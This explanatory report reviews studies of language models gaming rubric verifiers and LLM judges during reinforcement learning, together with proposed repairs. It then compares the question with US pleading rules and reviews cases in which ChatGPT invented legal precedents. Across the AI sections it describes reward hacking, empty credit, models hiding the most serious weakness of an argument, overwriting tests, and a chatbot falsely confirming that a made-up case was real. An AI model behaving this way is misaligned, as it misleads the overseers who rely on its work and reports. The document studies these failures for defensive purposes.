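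Suppose a rubric gives four points for a mechanism, three for a precedent, three for a weakest link and one for containing no false statements. An AI submits the false claim about street lights with the same mechanism and precedent as before. For the weakest link, it writes that "as with any local study, other factors may have played a part". That sentence would fit almost any claim about a town, but it states a weakness, so it earns all three points. The AI loses only the point for accuracy and scores 10 out of 11, or 0.91. Another AI makes a true claim about a kind of lock that no town has tried. It has no precedent to cite, so it scores 8 out of 11, or 0.73.

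Training usually makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average for a group of answers to the same question, and less likely if it scores below it.

### Credit for parts that aren't there

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways training can go wrong. A model can game the verifier, earning marks for content its answer lacks. It can also game the rubric, by including all the required content in an answer that is worse overall.

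The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions, using a weak verifier in some runs and a strong one in others. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83 per cent of the medical criteria and 76 per cent of the science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92 per cent of both. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit and measured how much of this new credit all three panel models rejected.

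With the weak verifier, the share of credit that the whole panel rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. The strong verifier kept the problem from growing, but the model still earned a good deal of undeserved credit. These figures are probably underestimates, because they leave out credit that only some of the panel rejected.

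The researchers sorted 53,447 of these mistakes by type. In 36 per cent, the criterion required several things and the answer contained only some of them. In 35 per cent, the verifier gave credit for something the answer never stated, or stated without the reason or qualification the criterion required. In the remaining 29 per cent, the answer only addressed the right topic or mentioned a related idea. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A verifier checking a template would be prone to similar mistakes. For example, it might give full marks for a precedent that names another town but includes nothing about whether its lights or burglaries resembled those in the claim.

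*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a cruder trick, in which a model repeats the rubric's words, for instance by stating that it has ensured safety.

The most direct test for empty credit is to delete the content and mark the answer again. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) did this with 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 removed everything that met a particular criterion and left the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. With the general statements removed and the required content left in place, the figures were 93.1 and 95.0 per cent. Removing the required content therefore lowered the rate of credit by only 11 to 25 percentage points more than removing the general statements did. GPT-5.5 may have missed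 some of the required content, which would make the verifiers look worse than they are.

In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a heart stent and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the response to include a question about where the patient lives. The model writes only that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier marks the criterion as met.

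A single mistake of this kind can reverse what the model learns. Suppose four answers deserve rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which average 0.55, but the verifier scores the second answer 0.2 too high. That answer now gets 0.7 against an average of 0.6, so training makes it more likely instead of less. The third answer was above the average but now equals it, so training no longer makes that answer more likely.

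Judges without rubrics also accept wrong answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school maths and asked a judge only whether each final answer was correct. The acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings of model and judge where Wang recorded it, but accuracy did not improve by more than four percentage points in any pairing. In one pairing, acceptance rose from 57 to 91 per cent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent.

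Larger judges from the same family lost less of their ability to reject wrong answers. When Wang trained the smallest model, the rate at which judges rejected its wrong answers eventually fell by 98 per cent for a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, 82 per cent for one with 3 billion and 37 per cent for one with 7 billion. But it fell by 85 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter judge from another family.

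### Every part present, and a worse answer

A perfect verifier would remove the undeserved credit, but it would still give three points to "other factors may have played a part". Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in the medical model they had trained with the strong verifier. The panel compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it. By majority vote, excluding ties, the figures were 86.3 and 82.2 per cent.

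Without the rubric, the panel rated the model's answers as more complete after training than before (5.63 versus 4.56 on a seven-point scale). But it rated them lower overall (3.89 versus 4.91), and lower on factual correctness (4.00 versus 4.85) and conciseness (2.80 versus 5.71). The answers had become nearly three times as long.

The likely reason is that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 8.6 per cent was for being correct or leaving out something unwanted.

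| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| List several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| State a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Include a safety warning | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Follow a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Make only correct statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
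| Leave out something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Safety warnings more than doubled, yet the panel's rating for safety fell from 5.76 to 5.61. A standard warning to consult a doctor is the closest thing in this experiment to an empty weakest link. It takes one sentence, fits nearly every question and seems not to have helped the reader.

The evidence that the weights caused the decline is only correlational. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the presence criteria tended to be longer and contain more false claims, but their rate of false claims was no higher. When judging without a rubric, the panel was also told to score a long list with several errors below a short answer with none. That instruction is reasonable, but it probably widened the gap between the two sets of verdicts.

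A template is easier to fill emptily than these rubrics. About half of the rubrics' weight goes to specific facts, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and a model can earn those marks only by stating the facts. A template instruction such as "Name the weakest link" is more like a requirement to mention a topic or include a warning. The trained model improved most on those two kinds of criterion.

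The trained model also had to learn what earned marks, because it was not given the rubrics, whereas a template specifies what an argument must include. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the original model the medical rubric for each question, the panel's score for its answers rose from 0.25 to 0.75 without any training. Part of this rise came from the facts in the rubrics, which a template would not supply.

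### Which part would go first

A judge may have a weakness that a model never stumbles on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore proposed to predict the first flaw that training will exploit by multiplying two numbers, both measured before training starts:

exposure = how often the model produces the flaw × how often the judge accepts it

The rate at which a flaw earns rewards is how often the model produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it when it appears, so a flaw that the judge always accepts earns nothing if the model never produces it.

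They tested this by training a small model on maths problems against seven judges. They first taught the model to produce 14 kinds of worthless answer, with no real mathematics in them, each at a low, controlled rate. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model later exploited at least one kind. The kind with the highest exposure came first in all 12 runs. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six, and the kind that the model produced most often came first in two.

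In six further runs, the researchers taught the model just two flaws, choosing one that the judge accepted more often and another that the model produced more often. Exposure again identified the first flaw every time. When they blocked the flaw that had dominated an earlier run and repeated the 300-step training, the model turned to another flaw only 10 or 20 steps later.

Models exploited flaws only on hard problems. On an easy problem, most answers in a group are right and earn the reward, so a worthless answer that is accepted scores only slightly above the group's average. On a hard problem, it may be the only answer in its group to earn anything. Each accepted worthless answer therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on training on hard problems as on easy ones.

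Nobody seems to have measured exposure for the parts of an argument template, so the following figures are invented and any conclusion from them is conjecture.

| Empty entry | How often the AI writes it | How often the judge accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weakness that hardly matters | 50% | 80% | 0.40 |
| A mechanism that would suit either side | 40% | 60% | 0.24 |
| An invented precedent | 5% | 90% | 0.045 |

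On these figures, the weakest-link field would become empty first, because models add harmless caveats all the time and judges see little wrong with them. The large rise in safety warnings among Mahmoud and colleagues' criteria is consistent with that. A designer who tested only the judge would worry most about invented precedents, because the judge accepts nearly all of them. If the judge looked up half of the precedents and caught every invented one among those, their exposure would fall to about 0.02.

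The invented precedent might still become a problem later. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second flaw replaced the first, and the judge always accepted the second more often. Once nearly every answer contains the same accepted flaw, that flaw no longer scores above average, but one that the judge accepts more often does. An AI whose arguments all had harmless weaknesses could then gain by inventing precedents, as long as it still invented one occasionally.

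The formula may not fit argument templates as well. Lyu and colleagues used one model with 1.5 billion parameters and had to teach it the flaws, because only 19 of the 174,760 answers it gave before training contained one. Each flaw took up the whole answer, so the flaws competed with one another, whereas an argument can have three empty entries at once. A flaw also spreads only if the judge accepts answers with it more often than the model's other answers. If the judge were just as likely to accept an argument that named a serious weakness, training would not favor naming a trivial one.

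### Attempts at repair

Fan and Yoon changed how the verifier awards credit. The verifier gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three. A vague statement of the argument's weakest link might get 0.8 for meeting the requirement but only 0.2 for content, so it would earn 0.2.

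Fan and Yoon also rewrote unclear criteria during training, gave more weight to criteria the model kept failing, and rewarded answers from which another model could extract the relevant facts. Together these changes raised the accuracy of three small models on questions about medical research by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points, compared with training on a fixed rubric. Removing the checks on content and evidence lowered one model family's scores on two other tests by 1.2 and 2.6 points, so the checks account for part of the benefit. They ran each version of the training only once.

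Their method also depended on changing the rubric as the model changed. A new model trained on the finished rubric alone scored 9.0 on a set of hard medical conversations, compared with 8.8 for an untrained model and 13.0 for one trained while the rubric was changing. This result is discouraging for designers who hope to write one good template and leave it unchanged.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests another fix, which is to make the scores less predictable. At each step, the training program ignores a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria and scores all the answers in a group on the rest. A stronger judge that played no part in training then scored the models on new questions. Late in training, the largest science model averaged 57.4 per cent if it was trained with half of the criteria dropped, and 50.4 per cent if it was trained with none dropped. The gains on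 medical questions were at most three points.

Dropping criteria slowed the decline without stopping it. The science model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak under ordinary training and 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. This makes sense, because a trick still earns marks whenever the criterion it exploits is used. The researchers also found it useful to drop similar criteria together. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a separate 50 per cent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5 per cent of the time.

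The method, at least in this form, would not help a template with only three parts, because it always keeps at least three criteria. A developer could instead grade one randomly chosen part of each argument, but an AI that fills in all three parts emptily would get the same average score.

Developers can also look for empty answers before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI tries to write a bad answer that gets full marks. If it succeeds and a separate judge confirms that the answer is bad, another AI rewrites the rubric to catch the fault, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. When used to pick the better of two answers, the original rubrics were right 70.1 per cent of the time, the repaired ones 77.1 per cent and the best rival method 74.0 per cent. Models trained on the repaired rubrics came first on 13 of 15 measures, although the study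 didn't test directly whether the models had stopped gaming the rubrics.

The rubrics improved without getting much longer, going from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one set of questions. Having the attacking AI describe possible faults in its own rubric helped little compared with making it write a bad answer that demonstrated one. With descriptions alone, accuracy reached only 71.7 per cent.

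A template designer could use the same procedure. The attacker would submit "other factors may have played a part" as the weakest link, and the designer might then require the AI to name something a reader could check and to say how much of the claimed effect would disappear if it were true. The AI could still choose unreported burglaries, but it would have to say how little difference they make, so a judge could see that the choice was trivial.

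When none of these repairs is enough, it helps to know when to stop training. A developer with a weak verifier sees the reward rise throughout training, even after the answers start to get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a stronger judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four of their main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score (r = 0.91 to 0.97), and with the weak verifier it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked.

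### Can a model name its real weakest link?

A revised template can require the AI to state a checkable weakness in its argument, but it can't make the AI choose the most serious one. That depends on whether the AI can identify the most serious weakness and will report it.

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries of texts, and the criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. The researchers also compared how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well it could explain what was wrong. The results suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they could not, or did not, put into their criticisms. Inability may be less of a problem now, since those models are very old and the critics in Elasky and colleagues' debates could often identify the exact input that made a program fail.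 But a model may still leave out flaws it could explain, and this matters more once training rewards it for doing so.

A good argument deals with its own weaknesses, so rewarding good arguments might encourage candour. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested such a reward at Google DeepMind. They took 156 moral dilemmas from nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that no course of action could satisfy both conflicting duties. A small model wrote eight arguments at a time about each dilemma, from an assigned standpoint such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs for their logic, their rhetoric and how well they dealt with opposing views, and was trained on its own verdicts.

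The model began to sound more certain. It used "must" and "should" more often, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. "May" and "might" also became more common, so it didn't become completely dogmatic. But people use the words that became rarer to give reasons and concede points, which is what a template is supposed to make an AI do.

After training, the model was more consistent on new dilemmas. Reversing the order of the two options changed its verdict 6.6 per cent of the time, down from 14.3 per cent. But its judgement did not improve. Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem in 7.5 per cent of cases, up from 5.2 per cent. When it was given each side's account of a quarrel in turn, it still agreed with the person giving the account about 44 per cent of the time.

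The judge's ability to assess arguments doesn't seem to have been the problem. When choosing between arguments written by people, it agreed with human ratings about 82 per cent of the time both before and after training, counting only the pairs it could decide both times. Training on a judge's verdicts can therefore fail to improve a model's judgement even when the judge recognises good arguments about as well as people do. The experiment used no template and only one size of model, and the researchers trained each version once.

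Training an AI on acceptance also rewards it for hiding the weakest link in its argument. Suppose a judge accepts the street light argument 80 per cent of the time when the AI discloses that some burglaries go unreported, but 30 per cent when it discloses that burglary fell just as much in towns that kept their old lights. Training will favour the first disclosure even if the AI has identified the second as more serious.

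OpenAI has tried to remove this incentive by rewarding the admission separately. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, the model can also report uncertainties, which are closer to what a weakest link should contain. The model writes its confession after its answer, and the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty.

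In January 2026 Barak, Wu, Chen and Joglekar, who work on the method, explained why they expect confessions to be harder to game than answers. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), they compare a confession to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. Unlike a real informant, the model keeps any reward it got for the bad behaviour and receives another for reporting it. They hypothesise that this will teach models to confess as honestly as possible.

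In the street light example, the AI would keep its 80 per cent chance of acceptance and earn an extra reward for writing about the neighbouring towns. But this works only if the judge doesn't read the confession before deciding, and a template includes the weakest link so that the judge will read it. A developer could get around this by hiding the weakest link from the judge during training and showing it to people once the AI is in use. Experiments would be needed to show whether an AI trained this way would stay candid once its admissions made it lose arguments.

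Somebody also has to decide whether a confession is honest. If a model has overwritten the tests for its own program, there may be a record of it, but somebody has to look up the figures to learn that burglary fell in the neighbouring towns. If the developer rewards whatever sounds candid, the AI can earn that reward as well by confessing to something harmless, such as unreported burglaries. In training, at least, a developer can use claims whose most serious flaw is already known and reward the AI only for naming that flaw.

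## Whether required contents screen out weak cases in court

Courts have required legal filings to contain certain parts for centuries. In the United States, a plaintiff begins a civil lawsuit by filing a complaint, which states what the defendant did and why the law provides a remedy. A defendant who thinks the complaint lacks something the pleading rules require can file a motion to dismiss. If the judge grants the motion, the case may end before either side has produced any evidence.

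A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss checks almost nothing, but assumes that the complaint's factual statements are true and asks whether they would add up to a valid claim. If the complaint survives, the case moves on to discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Most of the checking happens there, and it can be expensive. A pleading rule is therefore close to the weakest kind of argument template, which requires only that the parts be present, although since 2007 federal judges have also had to find the claim plausible.

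### Rules that swung between strict and loose

Under the old English common law, which the American colonies inherited, a plaintiff had to fit the case into one of a fixed set of "forms of action". In the traditional example, a man hit by a log thrown into a road had to sue in "trespass", but a man who tripped over it later had to sue in "trespass on the case". A plaintiff who picked the wrong form could lose, however badly he was hurt. Brescia (2012), in *The Iqbal Effect*, describes these rules as full of tricks and traps, because a court could throw out a case over one badly worded phrase.

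Lawyers also learned to fill in the forms with invented facts. The form called ejectment was meant for tenants who had been thrown off their land, but it was quicker than the forms meant for owners. So owners claimed that they had leased the land to a man named John Doe and that a Richard Roe had thrown him out. Everyone in the courtroom knew that neither man existed, but the courts did not let the defendant dispute the story, because the real question was who owned the land. The required claims no longer gave the judge any information, but lawyers kept writing them for about two hundred years.

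In 1848 New York abolished the forms of action and adopted the Field Code, which required a plain statement of the facts. Many other states copied the code. Lawyers then argued over what counted as a fact. A court might reject a statement that the defendant "wrongfully" kept the plaintiff's horse because it was a legal conclusion, or a statement that a neighbour saw the horse in the defendant's barn because it was only evidence.

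Charles Clark, the main author of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure of 1938, wanted to end these fights. Rule 8 requires only "a short and plain statement of the claim" that shows a right to a remedy. This became known as notice pleading, because the complaint only had to give the defendant notice of what the case was about. In *Conley v. Gibson* (1957), Black railway workers accused their union of doing nothing when the railway gave their jobs to white workers. The Supreme Court let the case proceed and said that a judge should dismiss a complaint only if "no set of facts" could entitle the plaintiff to win.

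That test lasted fifty years. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers alleged that the regional phone companies had agreed not to compete. Their main evidence was that the companies had stayed out of each other's territory, which each might have done for its own reasons. The Court worried that the cost of discovery would push companies into settling weak cases, and it ruled that a complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible.

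*Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) extended this standard to all federal civil cases. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man detained in New York after the September 11 attacks, alleged that senior officials had approved his harsh treatment because of his religion and national origin. The Court told judges to set aside a complaint's conclusions and then ask whether the remaining facts made the claim plausible. It held that the facts in Iqbal's complaint did not. It also wrote that discovery was not for "a plaintiff armed with nothing more than conclusions". *Notice Pleading's Quiet Return* (2025) argues that the Court has since moved very slightly back towards *Conley*.

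Michalski and Wood (2017), in *Twombly and Iqbal at the State Level*, describe two stories told throughout this history. In one, strict rules keep out plaintiffs who bring worthless cases to extract a settlement. In the other, the rules block wronged people who face powerful defendants holding all the documents. Both could be true. The rules make a court better at telling cases apart by merit only if they remove a larger share of the bad cases than of the good ones.

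### Counting dismissals

After *Iqbal*, the committee responsible for the federal civil rules asked the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, to find out what had changed. Cecil, Cort and colleagues (2011), in *Motions to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim After Iqbal*, compared 2006 with 2010 in 23 federal districts that handled about half of all federal civil cases. They excluded cases involving prisoners or people without lawyers. Defendants filed a motion to dismiss within the first 90 days in 4.0 per cent of cases in 2006 and 6.2 per cent in 2010.

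The researchers also read 700 rulings from 2006 and 1,221 from 2010.

| Ruling on the motion | 2006 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| Granted at least in part, and the plaintiff may rewrite the complaint | 20.9% | 35.3% |
| Granted at least in part, with no chance to rewrite | 45.0% | 39.7% |

Judges granted more motions to dismiss in 2010, but the whole increase came from rulings that let the plaintiff amend the complaint. The mix of cases had also changed. Disputes over mortgages and similar debts had tripled after the housing crash, and judges dismissed those more often. After adjusting for such differences, Cecil and colleagues found that final dismissals had become more common only in mortgage cases.

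Defenders of the new standard took this as proof that the critics had been wrong. The law professor Lonny Hoffman, in *Twombly and Iqbal's Measure*, objected that failing to prove an effect doesn't prove there was none. The samples were small enough to miss real changes, and in every type of case a motion was more likely to succeed in 2010 than in 2006. He also stressed that plaintiffs had become twice as likely to face a motion, which costs them money even if they win. That doubling is the adjusted figure for tort cases, such as personal injury, while the raw increase across all cases was about 50%.

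Other studies found larger effects, largely by including other people. Moore (2012), in *An Updated Quantitative Study of Iqbal's Impact on 12(b)(6) Motions*, collected 1,326 rulings from a legal database and included plaintiffs without lawyers. Judges granted 46 per cent of motions in full under *Conley* and 61 per cent under *Iqbal*. When Moore excluded people without lawyers and used roughly the same dates as Cecil and colleagues, the two studies nearly agreed. Both found that judges denied 34 per cent of motions in 2006, and the figures for 2010 were 27 and 25 per cent.

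Even among plaintiffs with lawyers, the effect may have depended on who was suing. Public Citizen's *Study shows Supreme Court's 2009 decision on pleading standards has significant impact* reports figures from the law professor Alexander Reinert. Before *Iqbal*, judges dismissed 42 per cent of the cases brought by individuals with lawyers, and afterwards they dismissed 59 per cent. For companies, the dismissal rate rose from 37 to 38 per cent. A company suing over a broken contract usually has the contract already, whereas a person suing over discrimination has to show what somebody else was thinking.

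### Why dismissal rates mislead

Even with perfect samples, all these figures would compare different sets of cases before and after *Twombly*, because people change what they file, contest and settle when the rules change. The economist and lawyer Jonah Gelbach explains how in *Locking the Doors to Discovery* (2012). Plaintiffs may not sue if they expect to lose early. Defendants may file motions they once would have thought hopeless. Either side may become more or less willing to settle before the judge rules.

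In an invented example, defendants challenge 100 complaints, of which 50 are sound and 50 are worthless. The judge dismisses 80 per cent of the worthless ones and 20 per cent of the sound ones, so the overall dismissal rate is 50 per cent. A stricter rule then takes effect, and the judge continues to dismiss the same share of each group.

| Who stops suing under the new rule | Sound cases left | Worthless cases left | Dismissal rate |
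|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 30 plaintiffs with worthless cases | 50 | 20 | 37% |
| 15 of each kind | 35 | 35 | 50% |
| 30 plaintiffs with sound cases | 20 | 50 | 63% |

If the rule deters people from filing weak cases, as its supporters want, the dismissal rate falls. If it deters people with strong cases, the rate rises, and to anyone who saw only the rate, it would look as if the court was being stricter with weak cases. If it deters both groups equally, the rate doesn't change.

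Gelbach could not observe the missing cases, but he found a way to put a minimum on one kind of harm. He counted plaintiffs as "negatively affected" if they lost at least one claim to a motion to dismiss after *Iqbal* but would have reached discovery or a settlement under the old rule. Gelbach (2015), in *Can We Learn Anything About Pleading Changes from Existing Data*, gives the formula for the smallest share this could be, among cases facing a motion:

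minimum share = (g₂ − g₁) + g₁ × m

Here g₁ and g₂ are the shares of motions that succeeded before and after the change, and m is the share of the later motions that is due to the growth in filing. In employment discrimination cases, the success rate went from 60.9 to 61.1 per cent. But defendants filed more motions, and m was 0.25, so for every 100 motions in 2010 there would have been only 75 in 2006. About 61 of the 100 succeeded, and about 46 of the 75 would have, so at least 15 more plaintiffs lost.

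The minimum was 15.4 per cent for employment discrimination, 18.1 per cent for civil rights, and 21.5 per cent for contract, tort and most other cases. A study of dismissal rates alone would have missed most of this. The calculation assumes that the underlying disputes stayed much the same through a severe recession. It also can't show whether the plaintiffs who lost out had been telling the truth, and if they hadn't, the rule was working.

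### Watching the parties as well as the judges

Later researchers tried to avoid the selection problem by studying the behaviour of everyone involved. Hubbard (2017), in *The Effects of Twombly and Iqbal*, used court records on more than 700,000 cases and a representative sample of nearly 2,000 whose complaints and dockets he and his assistants coded in detail. For plaintiffs with lawyers, he found little change in final dismissals, settlements or the number of cases filed, though lawyers changed how they wrote complaints and when they filed motions. For plaintiffs without lawyers, he found some evidence of possibly large effects.

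According to Hubbard's study, defendants file these motions in only about 6 per cent of cases. Gelbach's minimum of 15 to 21 per cent of those cases therefore comes to about 1 per cent of all lawsuits, though the true figure could be higher.

Michalski and Wood avoided the recession problem by comparing Nebraska, whose courts switched from notice pleading to plausibility in 2010, with up to 12 other states that had usable records and kept their old rules. The recession hit all of them, so a change that appeared only in Nebraska would probably be due to the rule. State courts seemed a good place to look for an effect, since their cases are smaller and many of their judges have to win elections and get through heavy caseloads. But in data from 2006 to 2013, Nebraska's plaintiffs filed about as many cases after the switch as before, and their complaints did not get longer or contain more claims.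 Michalski and Wood also found no increase in motions to dismiss or in the share that succeeded, but their data on motions were poorer.

Perhaps most lawyers already wrote complaints that would pass. In an earlier article, Hubbard argued that plaintiffs would usually file detailed complaints even if no rule required it. A lawyer who gets paid only if the client wins has little reason to take a case without merit, and a detailed complaint may persuade the other side to settle. These plaintiffs resemble the good sellers in Grossman's model, who prove their quality without being required to.

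If that is right, a rule about contents mainly affects people who don't know how to satisfy it. Someone without a lawyer may have a good claim but describe it badly. This is a problem for using similar rules on AI, because language models are good at satisfying them.

### Did the surviving cases get better?

In *Material Facts in the Debate Over Twombly and Iqbal*, Gelbach (2016) also tried to measure whether the new standard kept the right cases, using nearly 2,000 randomly chosen employment discrimination and contract cases. After discovery, a defendant can ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the plaintiff's evidence is too weak for a trial. If plausibility pleading had removed weak cases early, the remaining cases should have done better at summary judgment.

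In the 1,068 employment cases in Gelbach's main analysis, plaintiffs defeated the defendant's entire motion 18.3 per cent of the time before *Twombly* and 17.1 per cent after *Iqbal*. He estimated the change at between a fall of 5.5 percentage points and a rise of 3.2, so the rule could have helped, harmed or done nothing. He concluded that data may never show whether plausibility pleading filters cases by merit. In *The Twiqbal Puzzle and Empirical Study of Civil Procedure*, Engstrom (2013) counted about twenty studies of the two decisions, none of which had settled the question.

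Cecil and colleagues describe an older and more direct study by Reinert, who looked at cases from the 1990s in which a trial judge had dismissed the complaint and an appeals court had revived it. He regarded these as thinly worded cases that would fail for good after *Iqbal*. Once revived, they succeeded about as often as civil cases in general, so a thin complaint was a poor guide to the strength of the case. The result may not apply to all thin complaints, however, because these plaintiffs thought their cases worth an appeal and then won it.

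### The securities law of 1995

Securities fraud suits are a better test because Congress imposed a much stricter rule on them and researchers had some way to tell strong cases from weak ones. When a company's share price collapses, shareholders often sue it together, claiming that its managers lied. By the early 1990s, companies were complaining that lawyers filed such suits after any sharp fall in price, knowing that a company would rather pay a small settlement than go through discovery. Congress responded by passing the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act over President Clinton's veto in December 1995.

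The Act is close to an argument template. The complaint must identify every misleading statement and explain why it was misleading. It must also give specific facts that create a "strong inference" that the defendant intended to deceive. The plaintiff gets no discovery until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss, so those facts have to come from other sources.

At first the law seemed to have worked. In *Do the Merits Matter More*, Pritchard, Johnson and Nelson (2002) compared computer companies that shareholders had sued with similar companies they had not sued. Suspicious accounting and share sales by insiders predicted which companies were sued after the law passed, but not before. The researchers took this as a sign that frivolous suits had declined.

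The same pattern could also appear if the Act screened out sound suits rather than worthless ones. Suppose that before the Act, shareholders brought worthless suits, sound suits with public evidence of fraud, and sound suits whose evidence was still inside the company. If the Act removed only the last group, a larger share of the remaining suits would involve visible signs of fraud, even though every worthless suit remained. Choi (2004) pointed out this ambiguity in a study of companies that had recently gone public.

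Nelson and Pritchard, who had co-written the computer study, then joined Choi to separate the explanations. In *The Screening Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act* (2009), the three collected suits from 1991 to 1995 and from 1996 to 2000, and matched each sued company with an unsued one in the same industry. They used data from the later period to build a statistical model of which companies attract a suit under the strict rule. They then applied the model to the earlier period to see which of the old suits lawyers would probably not have filed if the Act had been in force.

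Trials are rare in this field, so they sorted the old suits by outcome, treating a dismissal or a very small settlement as a sign of a nuisance suit and a larger settlement as a sign of merit. They found no statistically significant evidence that the Act would have discouraged the nuisance suits, but it would have discouraged a substantial share of the suits that had won larger settlements. This effect was strongest for suits without abnormal insider trading or "hard evidence", which meant an announcement by the company that it was correcting its accounts or by the regulator that it was investigating.

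On these measures, the rule screened in the wrong direction. The measures are rough because a company with a weak case against it may still pay a lot to avoid a risk of ruin, and Hoffman's warning about null results applies here too. Choi and colleagues also found much weaker signs of the effect in how cases ended than in which cases lawyers filed. Shareholders may even have welcomed the law, since share prices fell on news of the veto and rose when Congress overrode it, although other researchers have interpreted the price movements the opposite way. Law360's *30 Years On, PSLRA Debates Still Rage in Securities Cases* (2025) reports that people still disagree about how far the Act has reduced frivolous suits.

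The total number of suits dipped and then returned to its old level, so it is little help in judging whether weak cases were screened out. The kind of case that lawyers look for does seem to have changed. Allegations of false accounting and insider trading became more common, and allegations of over-optimistic forecasts became less common. If a company has already corrected its accounts or the regulator is investigating, lawyers can easily supply the required facts because an accountant or an official has done some of the checking. The rule therefore favored cases that somebody had already looked into, which is sensible but leaves out any fraud that nobody has noticed yet.

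### Plaintiffs who cannot know the facts

Critics of *Twombly* and *Iqbal* say plaintiffs face a Catch-22, because they need certain facts to get discovery and need discovery to get those facts. For example, a woman who suspects her manager refused her a promotion because of her race can say who got the job and what her own record was, but the email in which the manager gave his real reasons is on the company's server.

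A required part can separate true claims from false ones quite well and still do this sort of damage. Suppose 100 workers were discriminated against by their employers and another 100 wrongly believe they were. Thirty of the first group can cite a fact as specific as a colleague who saw the email, and five of the second group can cite something that looks just as good. If courts require such a fact, they accept 30 per cent of the true claims and 5 per cent of the false ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, nearly as high as that of Template A at the start of this report, and six out of seven accepted claims are true. But 70 of the 100 workers with true claims never get to discovery, where they could have proved them.

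*Conclusory Pleading on the U.S. Courts of Appeals After Iqbal* finds that arguments over whether a complaint states facts or mere conclusions came up in 6 per cent of dismissal appeals before *Twombly* and 12 per cent in the decade after *Iqbal*. These arguments were nearly three times as common in civil rights claims as in others. Plaintiffs were more likely to win appeals that involved them, so trial judges may have used this ground to dismiss some complaints that deserved a hearing.

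Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which makes lawyers responsible for what they sign, lets them allege something they cannot yet support if they say so and expect discovery to support it. An argument template could allow the same. An AI that lacked the burglary figures for neighbouring towns could say that it had not seen them and that they would show whether the new street lights made any difference. That is more useful to a judge than an invented comparison, if the judge is willing to get the figures.

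### Precedents that do not exist

Courts have also seen what happens when a language model has to supply precedents. Lawyers must support their arguments with earlier decisions, and since 2022 many have asked chatbots to find those decisions. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. His lawyers answered the airline's motion to dismiss with a brief that cited several decisions ChatGPT had made up. The citations had the right form, with plausible names, courts and dates.

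The airline's lawyers could not find the cases and told the judge, who ordered copies. The passenger's lawyers then filed the text of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined them $5,000 and made them write to the real judges whose names appeared on the false opinions. One of the lawyers had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT if it was real, and ChatGPT said it was. Searching an independent database gave protection against the fake cases, but requesting more text did not, because ChatGPT could supply that too.

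Fake precedents got through when nobody checked them. In a Georgia divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, a trial judge signed an order that relied on two decisions that did not exist. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and in 2025 the appeals court threw out the order and fined the husband's lawyer $2,500. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in California the same year, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in a lawyer's opening brief were false. The opponents had not noticed, and the appeals judges found the problem themselves. The judges fined the lawyer $10,000 and refused to award the opponents their legal fees, partly because the opponents had not reported the false quotations.

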